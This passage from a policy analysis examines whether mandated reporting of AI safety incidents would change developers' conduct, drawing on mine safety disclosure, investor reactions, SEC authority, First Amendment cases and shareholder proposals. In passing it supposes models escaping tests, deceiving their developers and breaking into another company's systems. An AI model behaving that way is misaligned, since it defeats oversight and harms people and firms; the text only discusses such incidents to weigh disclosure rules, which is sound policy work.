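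The third difference is the number of comparable sites. With more than 26,000 mines, researchers could detect a change of 11%. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a law would probably cover all of them, leaving none for comparison. Suppose a developer recorded 80 escapes one year and 70 the next, a fall of about 13%. If the underlying rate had not changed and escapes were independent of each other, the two totals would still typically differ by about 12. So even if a law worked as well for AI as section 1503 did for mines, researchers might not be able to show it.

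Investors might also care less about AI incident reports than about mine safety reports. An imminent danger order stops work in part of a mine, which immediately costs the company money, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a dangerous test. Christensen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to private companies, which have no public share price. That caveat applies to OpenAI but no longer to Anthropic. Some AI incidents also show that a model is more capable than people thought, which investors may regard as good news.

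Mine managers usually know how to make a mine safer, even if doing so would slow production. AI developers know how to prevent some incidents, for example by cutting test systems off from the internet, but they do not know how to ensure that a model never deceives them. Publicity cannot give them a way to do that, though it may lead companies to spend more on looking for one.

Section 1503 changed conduct even though the records were already public. Reports on AI incidents could have a larger effect because they would often contain facts that nobody outside the company knew. But the company would also have more to gain by leaving those facts out.

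Something similar to the mine result has already happened with AI, in a case where most of these conditions held. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems for identifying gender from photographs. The systems misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released versions with smaller gaps within months of the results becoming public. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a follow-up to this audit as evidence that publicity can make AI providers reduce risks. Reports on dangerous capabilities rarely have all the advantages of this audit, which had independent testers, countable errors, comparable products and companies that knew how to fix the problem.

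### Share prices and filings after AI incidents

Research on how investors react to AI incidents is recent and inconsistent. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average short-term loss of 21% of share value at five US firms, and a loss of 0.13% over three days across the industry. A loss of 21% would worry a board, but the average covers only five firms, and one that was already in trouble could account for much of it.

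Large losses also don't necessarily reflect harm to people. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) cites Alphabet, which lost more than $100 billion in market value as critics questioned whether it was technically ready to compete in AI. Air Canada, by contrast, had to refund only $482 over an AI-related incident, besides its legal costs. Alphabet's investors worried that it was falling behind its rivals, a concern that could push a developer to release models sooner.

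*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk by subject and tested whether companies' exposure to each subject helped explain their returns. The results differed by subject. News on one subject was closely tied to AI governance and regulation, so investors may be responding partly to possible government action rather than to the danger itself.

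According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. This may be because the disclosure led investors to allow for the danger in advance. Or companies that disclose AI risks may differ in other ways; for instance, they may be larger, so a single incident matters less to them.

When a mining company reported a specific dangerous event on Form 8-K, its share price fell more than it had without the filing. An AI company's share price falls less after an event that its risk factors had described as possible. If the warning itself reduces the fall, it has the opposite effect on managers from the mine filings, because a developer could protect its share price by adding a sentence about misuse to its annual report, which is much cheaper than preventing misuse. Section 1503 avoids this problem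 by requiring companies to report events and counts, a requirement that a general warning would not meet.

AI companies seldom file anything equivalent. Chincholikar and Chawla looked for AI incidents in later SEC filings and found the specific incident disclosed in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.7% that Allmendinger and colleagues found with a different method. Investors can hardly punish companies for incidents they never hear about, so the lack of pressure from AI filings so far is weak evidence of what a rule like section 1503 would do.

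Companies that changed dangerous AI systems were usually responding to someone other than investors. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after the accident in San Francisco. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved its $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than to securities filings. They suggest that filings may still help indirectly, because a company that lists a risk may also start to monitor it. Nobody has tested this for AI.

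## Legal limits on compelled disclosure

A federal rule that made AI developers report events and counts, as section 1503 does for mines, would need either a new act of Congress or an agency with the power to write it. It would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as people from being made to speak. A state rule would face the same challenge, and Congress could override the rule.

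### What the SEC may require

The SEC's fullest recent account of its own powers concerns climate change. In March 2024 it adopted rules requiring registrants to report material climate risks and how their boards oversee them. Some large companies also had to report material greenhouse gas emissions. The rules drew lawsuits from Republican-led states and industry groups, which thought they went too far, and from environmental groups, which thought they did too little. The SEC suspended the rules in April 2024, before they took effect, and stopped defending them after that year's election. The appeals court put the case on hold while the agency reconsidered, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

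On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to cancel the rules. It argued that it had never had the power to adopt them and estimated that canceling them would save companies about $4.9 billion a year.

In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC concludes that any disclosure it adds must be comparable to those Congress has listed, which concern a company's business or finances. The Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 things that a registration statement must contain, such as the company's business, its capital structure and its directors' pay. It also lets the SEC require "such other information" as is necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 has a similar list of 12 categories. If one of them does not fit a class of companies, the SEC must replace it with information "of comparable character". The SEC argues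 that without this limit, it could demand information on any subject that some investors cared about.

The agency also objects that rules about how a board oversees climate risk push companies to manage that risk in a particular way, which is a matter for state corporate law. It further argues that, under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance.

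Dewey makes the best case against this reading in *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* (2026). She argues that "such other information" gives the SEC a broad power, which it has used for decades. It added risk factors in the 1960s and management's discussion of results in the 1980s, and neither has a direct counterpart in the 1933 list. The SEC could answer that both concern the company's own business, so they are comparable to the items Congress listed. The dispute is over how closely a disclosure must relate to a company's finances. Courts will decide that themselves, because since 2024 they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A later SEC could reverse its position, but opponents of an AI rule would quote the 2026 proposal against it.

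Whether an AI safety rule would survive the narrow reading depends on what the rule required:

- A Form 8-K item for AI failures that materially hurt the business, like the one Strauss and colleagues propose, would probably survive. It resembles the item on cyberattacks.
- A standing section on how the board oversees AI would be in more danger, because the SEC objects to the same requirement in the climate rules. Item 106 already requires such a description for cybersecurity, so the reading casts some doubt on that item too.
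- A duty to report dangers to people outside the company, whatever their effect on its finances, would almost certainly fail.

This reading therefore favors the rules that would add least to what companies must already disclose. A rule limited to AI developers would have a better chance of being upheld than one covering every registrant. The SEC acknowledges that it has sometimes required disclosures tailored to the risks of a particular industry, and Anthropic has told investors that a serious incident could badly damage its business.

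Congress can remove the problem by ordering the rule. It did so in the Dodd-Frank Act for conflict minerals, mine safety and extraction payments. Courts later struck down part of the conflict minerals rule and all of the first extraction payments rule, but they did so for other reasons. In its proposal, the SEC accepts that it may pursue wider social goals when Congress has specifically told it to. The AUDIT AI Act would give it such an instruction, although the act mostly covers financial and supply risks.

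### How Congress can cancel a rule

Congress can cancel a new SEC rule even if the rule is within the agency's powers. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a new agency rule by a simple majority in each chamber, usually within 60 working days, if the president signs the resolution. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. Congress canceled the second extraction payments rule this way in 2017.

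Rules issued in the last months of a presidency are the most vulnerable to cancellation, because the next Congress gets a new period in which to cancel them. To make an AI rule last, the SEC would have to finish it well before an election that might change the president. Congress can also use the act to cancel rules that reduce reporting. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but President Trump could veto their resolutions. If the SEC completes its current plans in 2027, the resulting rules will be too old for a new Congress to cancel under the act in 2029, and a future SEC would have to write replacements.

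### Free speech and compelled reports

Courts review disclosure laws more or less strictly depending on what the laws require a company to say. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may make a business include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

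Other laws about commercial speech face intermediate scrutiny, which means they must directly advance a substantial public interest without going much further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* challenged the conflict minerals rule. The rule required companies that could not show their suppliers' minerals were conflict free to state, in a filing and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down this requirement in 2014 and again in 2015. In the second ruling, the majority held that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and product labels, and that the statement was neither. It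 added that the statement was controversial in any case, because it implied that the company shared moral responsibility for a war. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, reasoning that the phrase was factual because the law defined it, and that companies could explain it in their own words. The rest of the rule survived, so companies still had to report what they had learned about their minerals.

The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, made a similar distinction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to publish their terms of service. It also required them to report to the attorney general whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with each. The court held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on contested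 political questions. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce that requirement, but the requirement to publish terms of service remained in effect.

### The climate ruling of November 2026

The closest guide for AI laws is now a Ninth Circuit decision of November 9, 2026 on two California climate laws signed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations, from the energy they buy and, starting in 2027, from their suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

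The Chamber of Commerce argued that climate risk reports have nothing to do with selling a product and that investors' "curiosity" cannot justify requiring them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). California replied that a company can report a risk without taking a political view. Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* gives the state's example of a company that discloses supply problems caused by the war in Ukraine without commenting on the war.

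The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to disclose their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these disclosures as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It held that requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to publish climate risk reports, probably violates the First Amendment. A company would have to collect emissions data from its suppliers and customers or use industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough. It rejected the risk reports because they require predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputations, and judgments about how climate change should affect a company's strategy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

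The ruling is preliminary, and a lower court must still decide whether the valid part of SB 253 can stand alone. One of the three judges, Mark Bennett, would have blocked both laws entirely. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he does not think a report becomes commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. If a larger panel or the Supreme Court agreed with him, most mandatory public reporting on AI safety would be in doubt.

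The same court is already considering a challenge by the developer xAI to a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. A district court refused to block the law, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Dorothy Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeals judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case at a hearing on November 18 and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change.

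This line of cases has benefited others besides companies, and not all of the blocked laws are progressive. On October 31 a federal judge blocked an Oklahoma law that would have required firms that advise shareholders on voting to disclose whether financial analysis supported their advice against management. Simpson Thacher (2026) lists similar rulings in Kansas, Indiana and Texas.

### Three sample duties

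| Duty | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| List safety incidents | A company's own emissions | Probably valid |
| Describe a safety framework | Between publishing terms of service and reporting climate risks | Uncertain |
| Rate one's own catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports; the "conflict free" statement | Probably invalid |

A list of incidents concerns past events in the developer's own systems. The developer sells access to its models, so whether one of them broke into another company is a fact about the product, although an opponent could argue, following Judge Bennett, that the list is not part of any sale. The duty to report would be hardest to defend where it depended on judgment, such as SB 53's test of whether an event materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI's list of observable events would be easier to defend. If developers also had to report what went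 wrong inside their customers' products, they could object that other people have the facts, as companies did over suppliers' emissions.

The duty to describe a safety framework is harder to classify. In its favor, SB 53 lets a developer describe its own practices in its own words, and a customer choosing between models has a practical reason to read the descriptions. But the state chooses the topics, so a company whose managers regard loss of control over AI as science fiction must still explain how it manages that danger. California lost when it made much the same argument for its climate risk reports, that companies only have to describe what they do. A law could reduce the problem by accepting "we have no such practice" as a complete answer.

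A law requiring AI developers to publish estimates of their own catastrophic risk would probably face strict scrutiny. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Experts disagree at least as much about AI catastrophes. California's best argument would be that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and that only the developer has the evidence, whereas a state can estimate emissions itself. A court might still find that the state could require the test results without the estimate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, so a court could uphold part of that duty and strike down the rest.

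Evidence that disclosure changes companies' conduct also matters in these cases. California lost on the requirement to report suppliers' emissions partly because it had submitted no evidence that reporting would reduce them. A state defending an AI law under strict scrutiny could cite the mine safety study, but it would have almost no evidence from AI itself.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

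Congress can override state AI laws but had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

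An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court, and a federal agency has to find the power in an existing statute. The Federal Communications Commission would have difficulty finding that power, since Congress gave it authority over telephone, broadcast and similar networks, not over AI models.

Supporters of a single national rule reasonably object to duplication. From January 2027, a developer will have to report the same incident to California and New York by different deadlines, and a few large states will in effect set policy for the whole country. But the state laws are so similar that the extra cost is small for a company that spends billions on training. SB 53 also allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. The greater danger is that Congress overrides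 the state laws without replacing them, which would leave developers with no specific duty to report safety incidents to any American authority. The three main federal bills on frontier AI have moved away from this and would now leave stronger state laws in force.

Even without a federal statute, a company could still argue that a state law burdens interstate trade too heavily, as business groups did against California's climate laws. That argument has been weak since 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the farms affected were in other states.

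Dewey points out a tension in the administration's position. The SEC defends its withdrawal from climate disclosure partly by saying that corporate governance belongs to the states, while the president's order targets states that require disclosure about AI. Together, the two arguments would leave few authorities able to require AI disclosure.

### The SEC's plans to reduce reporting

The SEC also plans to reduce reporting overall. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), Paul Atkins repeats his complaint that immaterial detail obscures what investors need, and links the reporting burden to a 40% fall in the number of public companies. He sees merit in a "materiality overlay", which would let a company skip any item in Regulation S-K that was immaterial to it. No item currently requires disclosure about AI safety, so the overlay would change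 little for now. But if the SEC later added an AI section, a company as large as Alphabet could omit most of it as immaterial.

Atkins is right that length can hide what matters, and Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors are a good example. But no rule required 93 pages. Companies list every danger because they fear lawsuits, and Atkins says some keep passages only because a competitor's filing has them. Shorter rules may not shorten those lists. On AI, filings most lack specific facts about incidents.

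The proposal to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter would delay even general warnings. In a quarterly report, Meta reworded its warning about AI vulnerabilities less than two weeks after hackers began exploiting its support assistant. On a half-yearly schedule, Meta could have waited until summer to make that change.

The SEC has also proposed replacing its five classes of public company with two. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) reports that the threshold for full duties would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, which would exempt about 81% of reporting companies. Exempt companies could disclose less about executive pay and would not have to hold a shareholder vote on it or have an auditor attest to their financial controls.

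A company worth more than $1 trillion is far above this threshold, but the proposal also gives "all newly public companies" at least five years of relief, according to A&O Shearman. If the final rule has no upper size limit and covers companies that have already listed, Anthropic would qualify until late 2031 and SpaceX until the middle of that year. Most of the relief concerns finance and pay, but the smallest registrants may already omit risk factors from their annual reports. If the SEC extended that exemption to every company that receives relief, Anthropic could stop publishing the section that now contains most of its disclosures to investors about AI risk, though it would still have to avoid misleading them.

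### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders can ask for information that no rule requires companies to disclose. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, an investor who has held a modest number of shares for long enough can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and the company must include it in its voting materials. The vote is usually advisory. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American labor unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and their ethical guidelines for it. Apple tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, arguing that it concerned ordinary business, but SEC staff disagreed. Neither proposal passed, but they received about 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix, enough support that a board would find it hard to ignore.

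SEC staff have since stopped intervening in such disputes, and on September 16, 2026 the agency proposed to abolish the rule. It argues that the rule exceeds the agency's powers and that states should decide which proposals shareholders may bring, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposals For The Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026). The SEC also says that proposals have become numerous and expensive, and that they seldom win a majority. Atkins notes that one person was the sole or lead sponsor of about 41% of the proposals voted on in the past year, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won.

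A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) observes that if Rule 14a-8 is unlawful now, it has presumably been unlawful for decades, and expects a lawsuit if the SEC goes ahead. Investor advocates call the rule a cornerstone of American corporate governance in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* (2026). Atkins reports that companies left out about as many proposals in 2026 as in 2025, even without the staff's supervision. That is some evidence that companies behave reasonably when unsupervised, but shareholders could still enforce the federal rule in court in 2026.

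Without the rule, an investor who wanted a vote on safety testing at an AI developer would depend on state law and the company's bylaws, or would have to pay to contact other shareholders directly. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already lets listed companies limit proposals to investors who own at least $1 million or 3% of the shares. Even under the present rule, outside shareholders have little power over Alphabet, whose founders hold about half the votes. Shareholders would lose more at companies like Apple, where those outside management hold nearly all the votes.
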